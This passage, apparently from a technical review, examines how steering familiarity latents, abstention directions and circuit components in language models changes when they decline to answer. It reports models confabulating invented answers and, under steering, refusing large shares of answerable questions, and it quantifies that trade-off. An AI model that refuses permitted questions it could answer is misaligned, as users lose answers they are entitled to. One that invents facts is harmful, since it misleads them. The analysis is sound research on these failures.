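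If this is how the edit works, it both triggers a stock reply and makes the stored fact harder for the model to retrieve. That does no harm when the question is about Wilson Brown, but when it is about a famous player, the edit suppresses the fact the user asked for.

### Abstention as the default

Anthropic's interpretability researchers described a more complete mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. They approximated the model's computation with a large set of interpretable features and traced which of them contributed to a particular output token. When a user asks which sport is played by Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model, Haiku outputs an apology and a statement that it can't find a record of him. A group of "can't answer" features produces the apology. Features that are active on any prompt in chat format help activate this group, so the model abstains by default. Features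 for unfamiliar names activate the group further.

When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers activate and suppress the "can't answer" group. The model then outputs "basketball".

The researchers tested this account by changing the features' activity. When they turned up the known-answer features on the Batkin question, Haiku named a sport at random, in one case chess. When they turned the same features down on the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words that suggest uncertainty. However, activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Haiku decline the Jordan question. The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' ordinary activity, which the researchers took as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

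On this account, the model can confabulate when the default is suppressed for a question it cannot answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several known-entity and known-answer features were active, though less than for Jordan. Apparently the familiar name was enough to switch off the default, even though the model could not supply a correct title. Turning these features down far enough made Haiku decline. Haiku also declined, with no change to its features, when asked the same question about a less famous researcher.

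The unknown-entity latent marks unfamiliar names, so it probably won't activate in cases like Karpathy, where a model recognises the name but lacks the fact. Ferrando and colleagues' selection also contains few such cases, because they discarded every entity that fell between their "known" and "unknown" labels.

They separately looked for a signal of upcoming errors in an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B, by excluding the questions it declined and comparing its activations before right and wrong answers. One latent predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. That is well above chance, but the latent would still rank many right answers as riskier than wrong ones. In ordinary text, it is active on passages about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. They used this latent only for prediction, not for steering.

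### Outside the natural range

The near-total abstention in Gemma 2 and the circuit in Haiku leave open whether Gemma 2 ordinarily relies on the unknown-entity latent when it abstains. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tested this directly on the two published latents in Gemma 2 2B.

They first replicated the original findings. On 800 held-out entities, the known-entity latent separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.87, and the unknown-entity latent did so with an AUROC of 0.75. They then applied the published steering with α = 400 to 400 questions about unknown entities. Abstention rose from 33% to 79%. The increase ranged from 42 percentage points for songs to 52 for films.

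That effect is large but well short of total abstention. Che and Li used the lowest published strength, four times as many questions and a different way of scoring. Ferrando and colleagues had searched replies for stock phrases, while Che and Li used GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, to judge each reply by its meaning. Its verdicts on abstention had a balanced accuracy of 94% against human labels. The two methods agreed almost exactly on the unsteered replies, but on the steered ones the phrase search counted 92% as abstentions, 13 points more than the judge. The gap may come from replies that hedged with a stock phrase and then guessed, which the judge counted as answers, or from text that fitted no category.

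The next test concerns the size of the edit. An SAE computes a score for each latent from the residual stream x:

p = w·x + b

The latent is active when its score p is high enough, and adding αd to x raises p by α(w·d). For the unknown-entity latent, w·d is about 0.28, so α = 400 adds about 113. Without steering, p at the last token of the name had a median of 4.8 and a maximum of 31.7 on questions about unknown entities. The published steering raises the median to about 118, nearly four times the unsteered maximum.

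Che and Li then set the latent to chosen values on 400 new questions, only at the last token of the name. Setting it to 15.5, near the top of its ordinary range, hardly changed how often the model abstained. The table also includes the published steering for comparison.

| Edit to the unknown-entity latent | Latent's score at the name | Abstention, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Natural value, last token of the name | 15.5 | 37.0% → 38.5% |
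| Extreme value, last token of the name | about 117 | 37.0% → 49.0% |
| Published steering, from that token to the end of the prompt | about 118 | 33.0% → 79.0% |

The 1.5-point change in the first row has a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2 points, so the true effect may be zero. The second and third rows reach about the same value at the name, but one raised abstention by 12 points and the other by 46. The questions came from the same pool, so most of the published effect probably comes from the tokens after the name. The model starts its reply from the last of these tokens, and a very large vector there may act on the reply itself rather than through the model's recognition of the name.

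A second experiment used natural variation in names. For example, "What genre is *Battlefield Play4Free*?" uses a video game's common name, and "What genre is BFP4F?" uses a rare abbreviation. Across 500 such pairs, accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name, and the known-entity latent was also higher. Copying the latent's value from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt changed accuracy by −0.2 points, while copying the whole residual stream at the same position recovered 10.6 points. The useful information was therefore in the residual stream at that position, but not in this latent.

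### Installation and removal

The most informative part of the audit swaps values between matched prompts. Che and Li paired 148 questions about known entities with 148 questions of the same type about unknown ones. Without any edit, Gemma 2 2B abstained on 45 of the known-entity questions and 86 of the unknown-entity questions, a gap of 41 questions, or 27.7 percentage points. If the labels are right, the 45 are false abstentions that occur even without steering. Che and Li then tried to account for the gap with a single feature.

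Installation takes the feature's value from an unknown-entity prompt and writes it into the matched known-entity prompt. Removal writes the known-entity value into the unknown-entity prompt. Both results are fractions of the gap:

installation = (rise in abstention on known-entity prompts) / gap

removal = (fall in abstention on unknown-entity prompts) / gap

An installation score of 1 means that the feature's ordinary value is enough to produce the whole difference in behaviour. A removal score of 1 means that the difference disappears without that value. The two scores can differ when several components are involved. If the components carry the same information, installing one may be enough, but removing one changes little because the others still supply it. If the components are all necessary, removing one has a large effect and installing one has little.

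Installing the unknown-entity latent raised abstention from 45 questions to 50, or 12% of the gap, and removing it lowered abstention from 86 to 83, or 7%. Neither change differs clearly from zero. The results rule out a dominant role for the latent's value at that token, but the experiment is small and the interval for installation extends to 34%, so the value could still account for up to about a third of the gap.

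Two other experiments show that such tests can detect a real effect. Che and Li built a direction for refusing on instruction, and setting it to a natural value at one token raised refusals by 29 points. In Pythia-70M, a tiny research model, they tested 147 features that earlier work linked to subject-verb agreement, such as the choice between "is" and "are". Installing these features and removing them each accounted for about 0.95 of the natural difference.

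The SAE may have split the concept of familiarity across many latents, leaving little of it in any single one. Che and Li therefore also built difference-in-means directions from known and unknown entities, one for Gemma and one for Llama 3.1 8B. They swapped the activation's component along each direction at the last token of the name. They also added a rescue test, in which they made an edit in an earlier layer that reduces abstention, restored the direction's natural value in a later layer, and measured how much of the lost abstention returned.

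| | Gap in points | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 27.7 | 0.12 | 0.07 | Not run |
| Known-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 27.7 | 0.05 | 0.20 | Not run |
| Difference in means, Gemma 2 2B | 27.7 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Difference in means, Llama 3.1 8B | 44.8 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |

In both models, the dense direction has a larger effect than the latents. In Gemma, removing the direction closes most of the gap, but installing it reproduces only about a quarter of it. In Llama, installing the direction reproduces nearly the whole gap, but removing it has little effect. Later parts of Llama may compensate for the missing signal, or other routes may carry it. Che and Li note that compensation could make the direction's contribution look smaller than it is.

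In the Llama experiment, setting the activation at one token to an ordinary value for unknown entities also raised abstention on questions about known entities from 30% to 70%. A modest edit, within the range the model produces by itself, was enough to cause substantial over-refusal.

### Why control is weaker evidence than it looks

In Ferrando and colleagues' experiment, a latent is active on unfamiliar names, and turning it up makes the model abstain. These results don't show that the model normally abstains because the latent is active. Adding a vector twice as long as the activation itself can affect any later computation that is sensitive to that direction, including computations that the latent's ordinary variation never affects. In that case, the edit would control the behaviour even though the latent isn't its usual cause.

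How the model normally decides whether to answer also matters in practice, because it affects which questions steering changes. If the model decides by means of the latent, a small push would change only the borderline questions, where the name is already almost unfamiliar enough for the model to refuse. The model would still answer questions about famous people. A push that works by overwhelming later layers has no such built-in selectivity. The added vector is the same for Wilson Brown and Michael Jordan, and Jordan's features may not be strong enough to counteract it.

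The audit doesn't contradict the original finding that removing the unknown-entity direction from the weights sharply reduced abstention. Che and Li's removal did not have this effect, but it acted at only one layer and token position, while the weight edit acts at all of them. Scope made a large difference in Che and Li's own control, where removing the instruction-refusal direction at one token lowered refusals by 6 points and deleting it everywhere lowered them by 45. So the model may well use the unknown-entity direction somewhere other than the last token of the name. But deleting a direction everywhere is a much blunter edit, and it may also disturb unrelated computations that use the same direction.

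### Two newer models

Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, repeated the search on Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model about ten times the size of Gemma 2 2B, and found the familiarity signal there too. The best single latent, in layer 31, separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.81. An ordinary probe reached 0.89 and a difference-in-means direction reached 0.86, but the test set was too small to show clearly that either was better than the latent. An SAE latent is easier to interpret, but in this experiment it was no better as a detector.

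Steering with that one latent did not improve the model's choice of when to abstain. Vicentino then removed the 200 most relevant latents at once, about 0.3% of the SAE's dictionary. A check of the answers cast doubt on whether these latents control abstention, even though removing them had an effect 4 to 8 standard deviations larger than removing 200 random latents. On questions about known entities, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77%, and right ones fell from 8% to none. By subtraction, replies that were neither right nor wrong, which would include abstentions, fell from 30% to 23%.

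The edit was therefore specific but harmful, since it made the model confabulate more. Comparison with a random control of equal size can show that a set of features matters, but not whether changing them helps or harms. Before steering, the model also answered only 8% of questions about "known" entities correctly, so it didn't know much about them, at least in the sense that matters here. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how steering would affect a model's answers to questions it reliably gets right.

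Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, had more success with a difference-in-means direction in Gemma-4-12B. The questions, in Polish, asked who a given athlete is. There were 42 well-known athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. The direction points from the obscure and invented names toward the well-known ones, and Brzezinka added it at layer 30, at every position:

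x_new = x + α·rms(x)·d, with rms(x) = ‖x‖/√3840

Here ‖x‖ is the length of the activation vector and 3,840 is the number of values in it. Since d has length 1, α = −24 adds a vector about 39% as long as the activation, and α = 8 adds one about 13% as long. Both are much smaller than the published edit to Gemma 2, but they are added at every position, including each new token of the answer.

Steering toward "familiar" at α = 8 reduced abstention on obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model fluently invented biographies. Steering the other way, at α = −24, raised abstention on the well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. None of the replies failed automatic checks for empty, repetitive or garbled text. Random directions of the same length produced no abstentions and made the output unusable, so the size of the steering vector alone is unlikely to explain the result. Brzezinka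 points out that this is a coarse control, since it doesn't show that familiarity is the only direction with this effect.

This is much cleaner control than in Gemma 2 2B. It does not show whether the model normally uses the direction, because the edit also acted on every token of the answer and Brzezinka tested it on the same athletes used to build the direction. The direction separated known from unknown names just as well on held-out athletes, with an AUROC of 0.80, but that check involved no steering. Some evidence suggests a link between the direction and abstention without steering, since the unsteered model's abstentions on well-known athletes were concentrated among those with weaker familiarity signals.

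Brzezinka also found that a familiarity signal isn't enough by itself to make a model decline. Qwen3-14B and the largest models of two Polish-language families, Bielik and PLLuM, never declined in 1,600 answers each, although a probe on their activations could separate real names from invented ones with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.93. Gemma 4 declined on 52% to 64% of answers about real people but only 3% about real cities. Later training had apparently made it cautious about biographies, and familiarity was only one input to that caution. The three other models may have no such caution for a familiarity direction to trigger.

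Every model here, from Gemma 2 2B to Qwen3.6-27B, has a familiarity signal, and some strong edits along it change abstention a great deal. The single latents explain ordinary abstention less well, and detecting unfamiliar names well doesn't guarantee control. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) also found this in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, where a direction detected fake entities perfectly but barely steered the model.

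### The other half of the test

With the edit, Gemma 2 abstained on nearly all of Ferrando and colleagues' 100 questions and on 79% of Che and Li's 400. All of these questions were about unknown entities, so an edit that made the model answer "I don't know" to everything would have scored 100% on both sets. These results therefore don't show whether the edit is selective.

The results on known entities are scattered and mostly discouraging. Steering made Gemma 2 2B decline a question about one famous basketball player, made Llama abstain more often, and made Gemma 4 abstain on all 42 well-known athletes. Brzezinka's Gemma 4 figure comes from the strongest steering, and weaker steering toward "unfamiliar" produced fewer abstentions, so there may be a strength at which the model declines most questions about invented athletes and still answers most about famous ones. Finding it would require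 measuring both rates at the same α, using questions about famous athletes that the model has been shown to answer correctly without steering.

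## Strengthening the directions and components that produce abstention

Steering on familiarity acts on names, but a model can recognise a name and still lack the fact a question asks for. Researchers can also compare questions that call for abstention with answerable ones and look for directions or components that make the model abstain. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) did this for Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, and measured abstention on both kinds of question at the same steering strength.

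### One push, two kinds of question

Each question came with a passage of text and counted as unanswerable if the passage didn't contain the answer. The prompt told the model to reply "unanswerable" in such cases. From each of four datasets, Lavi and colleagues took 1,200 examples, half of them unanswerable. They computed a difference-in-means direction at every layer and at each of the formatting tokens that follow the user's text. They then added each candidate direction to the activations on a separate set of validation questions and scored it:

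score = average of log(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability that the reply starts with "un", the first token of "unanswerable". The highest-scoring directions were near the middle of each network, at layer 16 of 32 in Llama and layer 26 or 27 of 48 in Gemma.

The average covers all the validation questions, including the answerable ones. A direction that makes the model abstain on everything therefore gets an excellent score, and the selected directions came close to doing that. These are mean abstention rates across the datasets:

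| Steering strength | Unanswerable questions | Answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| α = −2 | 19.4% | 2.0% |
| α = 2 | 96.8% | 95.2% |

At α = 2 the false answer rate is 3.2%, but the false abstention rate is 95.2%, so the model does about as well as it would by replying "unanswerable" to every question.

Any useful strengths must lie in between. Lavi and colleagues plotted the two rates for strengths α from −2 to 2. Both rise sharply with α, but they don't report the strength at which the rates are furthest apart. Their other experiments give a rough idea of how good the separation could be. Let s = x·d be the activation's component along the direction, with d of length 1. Steering raises s by α on every question. If the model abstained whenever s was above some threshold t, steering would have the same effect as lowering the threshold to t − α. The best strength would then put the threshold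 between the values of s for the two kinds of question.

Lavi and colleagues tested such thresholds by measuring s in the unsteered model. They fitted a threshold for Llama to SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. s was above the threshold on 80.3% of the unanswerable questions and 14.8% of the answerable ones, which separated the two groups far better than the model's replies did at either end of the steering range.

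The same threshold did badly on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. It flagged 97.9% of the unanswerable questions, but also 83.6% of the answerable ones. A threshold fitted to MuSiQue changed these figures to 76.7% and 22.8%, so the direction still helped distinguish the two kinds of question, and only the dividing point had moved. Abstention surely depends on more than s, so the comparison with steering is loose. But it suggests that a steering strength tuned on one dataset could cause heavy over-refusal on another.

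### Question pairs that differ in one place

Researchers often build difference-in-means directions from two unrelated datasets, such as questions about an invented world and real Google queries, which also differ in wording, length and topic. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared directions built in this way with directions built from matched pairs, such as:

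- Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?
- Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?

Itai and colleagues used pairs of queries that were identical except that one named something real, such as a novel, and the other named something invented. To make the pairs, they had a large language model, Kimi K3, replace the real name in a Google query with an invented name of the same type, such as a person or place. Automatic checks then removed pairs in which the invented name turned out to be real or other wording had changed, leaving 767 of 1,000. The researchers built the direction from 64 of these pairs and tested it on 128 others.

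They made similar pairs for ambiguous questions, for instance by deleting "2006" from a question about when the 2006 film *Casino Royale* came out. A third set paired harmful requests with harmless ones.

The main tests used Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model with 36 layers. Itai and colleagues scaled each direction to length 1, then added or subtracted it at one layer at a time, at strengths from 2 to 32. Another language model judged whether each reply abstained. The clearest results came at strength 16. In the middle layers, adding the direction lowered the false answer rate on invented names and ambiguous questions, but it also raised the false abstention rate. Subtracting the direction raised the false answer rate. For the direction built from invented names, the effect was largest at layer 19.

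The paper plots both rates for each layer without stating the size of either change, but it describes the extra abstention as excessive from moderate strengths upward. Random directions of the same length had no systematic effect on either rate, so the results depend on the vector's direction. Length also matters, because in some settings more than a tenth of the replies at strength 32 broke down into repetition or similar failures. Edits to the early layers often had this effect at strength 16.

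In a reasoning model, subtracting the direction can change the written reasoning as well as the final reply. When asked about the last no-hitter by the Eco Tough-Guys, an invented baseball team, the unmodified model reasoned and replied that no such team exists. With the direction subtracted, its reasoning placed the team in a real league, and it answered "June 15th, 2023". The effects at each layer were almost the same with reasoning turned on or off.

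The directions from matched pairs had larger effects than those from unrelated datasets for all three kinds of question, and these effects were noticeable even at small strengths. This is good evidence that unwanted differences between datasets dilute a direction. It is weaker evidence that matched pairs improve the trade-off, because the effects on both error rates were larger. A direction that prevents more false answers and also causes more false abstentions has a stronger effect, but may be no more selective. The graphs of rate against strength don't settle this, because Itai and colleagues picked the layer with the largest effect separately for each rate.

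The comparison also favours the matched pairs, because all the test questions were constructed in the same way as those pairs. Only the direction from unrelated datasets had to work on unfamiliar material. Itai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test questions from other sources and that they used only two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B. They also didn't check whether Qwen3-4B knew the answers to the real questions, so some of the abstentions counted as false may have been correct.

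Even with matched wording, the direction for invented names probably contains much of the familiarity signal that Ferrando and colleagues found, as well as a signal to abstain, because only the name changes within a pair. But it also contains something more general. Subtracting the direction for ambiguous questions made the model answer more questions about invented names, and in one case it named a composer for the national anthem of a country that doesn't exist. The cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.16, which is small but well above the 0.02 or so typical of random directions in this model. The direction for invented names also overlaps with the one for harmful requests, so steering on either can affect the other behaviour.

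### Confidence as a cause

Steering a model toward abstention might work by lowering its confidence in its answer, or it might trigger the words of a refusal without affecting confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tried to distinguish these explanations in Gemma 3 27B. They turned SimpleQA's short factual questions into multiple-choice questions with four answers and a fifth option for abstaining. One of the four answers was always correct, but the prompt warned that some questions might not have a correct answer among them. They measured confidence in an option as the probability the model gave to its number, rescaled to better match the model's actual accuracy.

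For the steering vector, Kumaran and colleagues used only questions that the model had answered correctly. They ranked these by a confidence margin:

margin = (confidence in the best answer) − (confidence in abstaining)

The vector is the average activation on 25 questions with a high margin minus the average on 25 with a low margin, taken at the last token of the prompt. Every answer in both groups was right, so the vector can't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. It was 3% as long as the activation and was multiplied by up to 2, so the largest edit was about 6% as long as the activation. In Ferrando and colleagues' experiments, the edit was about twice as long as the activation.

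Even so, its effect was large. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of 500 test questions. The strongest steering toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The steered rates are averages over edits at layers 30 to 40.

The edit barely improved the model's choice of which questions to answer. Accuracy on the questions it still answered was 59.2% at the low-confidence end and 53.7% at the high-confidence end. The table converts these figures into shares of all questions. The third row shows the calculated result of withholding the unsteered model's answers at random to give the same number of abstentions.

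| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 41.6% | 31.2% | 27.2% |
| Strongest push toward low confidence | 19.8% | 13.7% | 66.5% |
| Weighted coin toss | 19.1% | 14.4% | 66.5% |
| Strongest push toward high confidence | 49.9% | 43.1% | 7.0% |

The steered model did better than the coin by less than one percentage point. Even that difference is uncertain, because the unsteered row covers 1,000 questions and the steered rows cover only 500 of them. Steering more than halved both wrong and right answers.

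A likely reason is that the signal behind these abstentions only weakly predicts whether an answer is right. Kumaran and colleagues trained a probe on activations at the position they steered, the last token before the answer, and it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59. Lowering confidence along this direction therefore removes hesitant answers first, but on these difficult questions those answers are nearly as likely to be right as the others.

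Kumaran and colleagues conclude from the experiment that confidence drives the model's decision to abstain. They used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. About 67% of the experiment's effect on abstention passed through a shift of confidence between the real answers and the abstention option. Another 26% came from a change in how readily the model abstained at a given level of confidence.

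The first figure is less informative than it looks. The model outputs whichever of the five numbers has the highest probability, and "confidence" is that probability after an order-preserving rescaling. A shift of confidence toward option 5 is therefore almost the same thing as a rise in abstention, and the analysis was bound to find a strong link between them. Similarly, the vector is derived from the margin between answering and abstaining, so we should expect steering along it to change how often the model abstains.

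In another experiment, which avoids this circularity, Kumaran and colleagues first asked the questions with no option to abstain and recorded the model's confidence in its answers. This confidence predicted which questions the model would decline once it could abstain, both in Gemma and in three larger models. In GPT-4o it was a much better predictor than the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia. This is only a correlation, but together with the steering results it makes it plausible that confidence helps cause abstention. Steering with a vector built from the earlier confidence measurements would have tested this more cleanly.

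The task is also narrow. The model chose a number instead of writing an answer, so the experiment does not show how the same edit would affect replies in ordinary text.

### The commit-abstain margin

Adding a vector to the residual stream changes a model's answers but doesn't show which parts of the network normally push it toward answering or abstaining. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for those parts in ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used three sets of questions: open questions with no known answer, SQuAD 2.0, and a version of MuSiQue in which each unanswerable question is missing one of the documents needed to answer it.

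Before the model writes anything, it gives a score to every token that could come first. Nguyen and colleagues listed 17 tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Sorry", "Unclear" and the "I" of "I don't know". They treated all other tokens as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin is

Δ = (score of the likeliest answering token) − (score of the likeliest abstaining token)

If the two scores are 12.0 and 9.5, Δ is 2.5 and the model starts to answer. It starts to abstain when Δ is negative. The first token usually predicts whether the model will answer or abstain, since the sign of Δ matched the full reply on 97.6% of questions.

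The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was too high overall on the unanswerable ones and stayed positive on roughly three in ten of them.

The margin can be broken down because the residual stream is a running sum of outputs from the attention heads and from each layer's MLP, a block that processes each token position separately after the attention step. The score of a token is the product of the final stream with a fixed vector u for that token, so

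Δ = κ + v₁ + v₂ + …, with vₖ = (u_answer − u_abstain)·cₖ

Here cₖ is the output of component k, and κ collects the terms that don't come from any head or MLP. A positive vₖ pushes toward an answer and a negative one toward abstention. (The final scores also pass through a normalisation step, whose scale Nguyen and colleagues hold fixed so that the sum works.)

In one case, Llama 3.2 3B received an open research question about whether simple tools and data sharing could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. It answered yes by a margin of 7.9, to which the layer 19 MLP alone contributed 8.3. The MLPs in layers 21 and 27 contributed −2.3 and −2.7, far too little to reverse the outcome.

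### Which components matter, and when they act

To find the important components in general, Nguyen and colleagues gave each candidate a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. They left the model's weights alone and trained only the gates, in three steps:

1. Adjust the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. Starting from that result, continue the training with an added pressure that pushes every gate toward 1. A component whose gate closes anyway is called abstention-promoting.
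3. Starting again from the result of step 1, add a pressure that pushes every gate toward 0. A component whose gate stays open is called commitment-promoting.

Components whose gates simply follow the pressure have little effect on the margin. The remaining components form what the paper calls the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which contains between 2% and 12% of each model's heads and MLPs, with a median of 5.2%. The circuit's contributions and κ alone gave the right sign of Δ on 88% of questions.

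The two labels are misleading, though. What decides whether a gate opens or closes is mainly a difference:

diffₖ = (average vₖ on answerable questions) − (average vₖ on unanswerable questions)

The gate opens when a component's contribution on answerable questions minus its contribution on unanswerable ones is positive, and closes when this difference is negative. A component that contributes 0 on answerable questions and −2 on unanswerable ones does what a user would want, since it pushes toward abstention only where abstention is right. But its difference is +2, so the procedure labels it commitment-promoting. Nguyen and colleagues give the opposite example of a component that contributes 0.3 on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones, which counts as abstention-promoting even though it pushes toward an answer in both cases.

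This helps explain a result they call counterintuitive. When they removed the commitment-promoting components, the models answered more. On average, 31.7% of all questions changed from abstention to an answer, and 3.4% changed the other way. The margin also became much worse at separating the two kinds of question. Its AUROC fell by 0.17, compared with 0.07 when they removed the same number of random components. One would expect these effects if the group included many of the components that recognise unanswerable questions.

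The finding about timing is better supported, because part of it doesn't depend on the labels. Nguyen and colleagues added up the contributions layer by layer. The running total rose through the first 80% of the layers, whether the model correctly abstained or gave a false answer. It then fell steeply when the model abstained, but when the model gave a false answer, it kept rising until about 90% of the way through before falling. The push toward abstention thus comes late, and in the false answers it comes even later and is too weak to make the model abstain.

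The counts of labelled components show a similar but uneven pattern. By 60% of the way through the network, every model had more components that promote commitment than components that promote abstention, with a ratio of 5.5 in Llama 3.1 8B and 1.4 in Gemma 3 12B.

The breakdown is also limited because it credits a component only for what it writes directly into the difference between the two token scores. An early head that detects a missing fact and passes that information to later layers would get little credit for the resulting abstention. Some of the lateness may therefore reflect where the model turns its assessment into words, while the assessment itself may happen earlier. The middle-layer directions that Lavi and Itai found are consistent with this.

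### Turning the components up

If the push toward abstention is too weak, the obvious remedy is to strengthen it. Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the outputs of the abstention-promoting components by a factor α, and separately did the same with the commitment-promoting components. The table shows averages over the ten models. Its last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of questions on which the model correctly chose whether to answer or abstain, assuming equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.

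| | False answer rate | False abstention rate | Right choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 29.6% | 32.0% | 69.2% |
| Abstention-promoting components × 3 | 19.7% | 41.5% | 69.4% |
| Commitment-promoting components × 3 | 41.8% | 21.0% | 68.6% |

Amplifying the abstention-promoting components cut false answers by a third. It also raised false abstentions by almost the same number of percentage points, so the share of right choices hardly moved. The models abstained more often, but not more accurately. A small classifier trained on the components' contributions made far more accurate choices, which shows that the information needed to choose better was available.

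The selection rule makes such a trade-off likely. Multiplying a component's output by α directly adds (α − 1)vₖ to the margin. For a component labelled abstention-promoting, vₖ is on average lower on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. Amplifying it therefore pushes the model further toward abstaining on answerable questions, at least before later layers respond to the change.

The effect varied widely between models. In Qwen 3.5 4B the false answer rate fell from 38.0% to 14.7%, while in Gemma 3 4B it fell only from 43.3% to 40.9%. The improvement may be slightly overstated, because Nguyen and colleagues appear to have rerun only the unanswerable questions that each model had initially answered, which would miss any new false answers.

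A much larger factor doesn't finish the job. At α = 100 the average false answer rate was back up to about 26.5%, and at α = 1,000 it was practically the same. Normalisation explains why the rate stops changing. Before a layer processes the residual stream, the model divides the stream by its overall size, its root mean square or rms, and multiplies the result by fixed weights γ. Let R be the rest of the stream and h the component's output. Then

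γ(R + αh) / rms(R + αh) ≈ γh / rms(h), when αh is much larger than R

The factor α cancels, so increasing α beyond a certain point makes no difference. R also drops out, along with nearly everything earlier layers computed about the question, so later layers receive little more than the direction of h.

At moderate strength, the amplified output shifts the balance between answering and abstaining, but the result still depends on the question. At extreme strength, the result depends on what the direction of h produces by itself, which for the abstention-promoting components is often not an abstention. In four of the ten models, amplifying these components by α = 100 did not change the false answer rate at all. Amplifying the commitment-promoting components by the same factor reduced false abstentions to nearly zero in most models, because their directions are enough to produce an answer to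 almost any question.

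## Why answerable questions get refused too

Tripling the outputs of the components that promote abstention made Nguyen and colleagues' ten models abstain more often, but it did not make them better at choosing when to abstain. A simple model of the decision to abstain predicts this result and also estimates how many good answers will be lost for a given reduction in made-up answers.

### Moving a threshold

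Suppose that a model computes one score for each question and abstains when the score is below zero. The commit-abstain margin Δ is a score of this kind. Answerable questions tend to score higher than unanswerable ones, but the two groups overlap, so the model makes both kinds of error. Now suppose that steering lowers every question's score by the same amount s:

Δ_new = Δ − s

This has the same effect as leaving the scores alone and raising the threshold from 0 to s. The error rates become

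false answer rate = share of unanswerable questions with Δ ≥ s

false abstention rate = share of answerable questions with Δ < s

As s grows, the first rate can only fall and the second can only rise. AUROC stays the same because subtracting s from every score doesn't change the ranking of the questions. All of this holds for any distribution of scores.

This numerical example assumes that scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the mean is 0.65 for answerable questions and −0.60 for unanswerable ones. The AUROC is then about 0.81, and 27% of the unanswerable questions score above zero, which matches the averages for Nguyen and colleagues' models. The last two columns of the table apply the rates to 1,000 questions, 900 of them answerable.

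| Shift in every score | False answer rate | False abstention rate | Made-up answers prevented | Answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 26% | – | – |
| −0.5 | 14% | 44% | 14 | 164 |
| −1.0 | 5% | 64% | 22 | 341 |
| −1.5 | 2% | 80% | 26 | 490 |

A shift of −0.5 halves the false answer rate, but it also makes the model refuse, on average, about 12 answerable questions for each made-up answer it prevents. This ratio rises from about 9 at the start of the shift to about 16 by the time it reaches −0.5, because the threshold is moving into the denser part of the answerable group.

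The trade-off depends on the mix of questions as much as on the edit. If 900 of the 1,000 questions were unanswerable, the same shift would prevent 125 made-up answers and lose 18 good ones. It prevents as many made-up answers as it loses good ones when about 57% of the questions are unanswerable. Researchers usually test on sets that are half or entirely unanswerable, while most people presumably ask mostly questions that have answers. A balanced test therefore understates the share of good answers that would be lost in use.

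Whether the trade is worth making also depends on how much harm a made-up answer does. Take the scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues, with 1 point for a right answer and −L for a wrong one, and assume that every lost answer would have been right. The shift of −0.5 then pays off only if L is above 12 or so. At L = 9 the best threshold is 0.025, practically where the unsteered model already has it, and at L = 3 the model should answer more. (In practice some of the lost answers would have been wrong, which lowers the price.)

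Shifting the threshold is still better than withholding answers at random, because the model withholds its lowest-scoring answers first. At a false abstention rate of 44%, random withholding would cut the false answer rate to only 21%, compared with 14% for the shift. This advantage depends on how well the score separates the groups, which probably explains why steering did little better than random withholding in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment.

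A shift can also correct a badly placed threshold. If every score in the example started one point higher, the model would answer 66% of the unanswerable questions and abstain on only 5% of the answerable ones. A shift of −1 would return it to the first row of the table, which many users would prefer. So steering helps most when a model is far too ready to answer, and much less when it already balances the two errors.

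### Why the shift might be equal

At the very end of the network, the assumption of an equal shift is nearly exact. The margin is the final residual stream times the difference between two fixed token vectors. Leaving out the final normalisation, adding αd there gives

Δ_new = Δ + α(u_answer − u_abstain)·d

The added term is the same for all questions with the same two leading tokens. The final normalisation divides the whole margin by a positive number, so it can't change the margin's sign or the decision.

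Most edits act in the middle of the network, though, and the remaining layers process the result. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) derives an equal shift for this case too, assuming that the model represents a concept along a single direction and that a simple probe can read it there. Under these assumptions, adding m times that direction changes the log-odds of the concept, log(p / (1 − p)), by a constant times m, whatever the input.

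They tested the idea with personas such as a narcissist. Llama 3.1 8B had to say whether it would agree with a given statement, after seeing up to 128 examples of answers in keeping with the persona. Their formula was

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−β)

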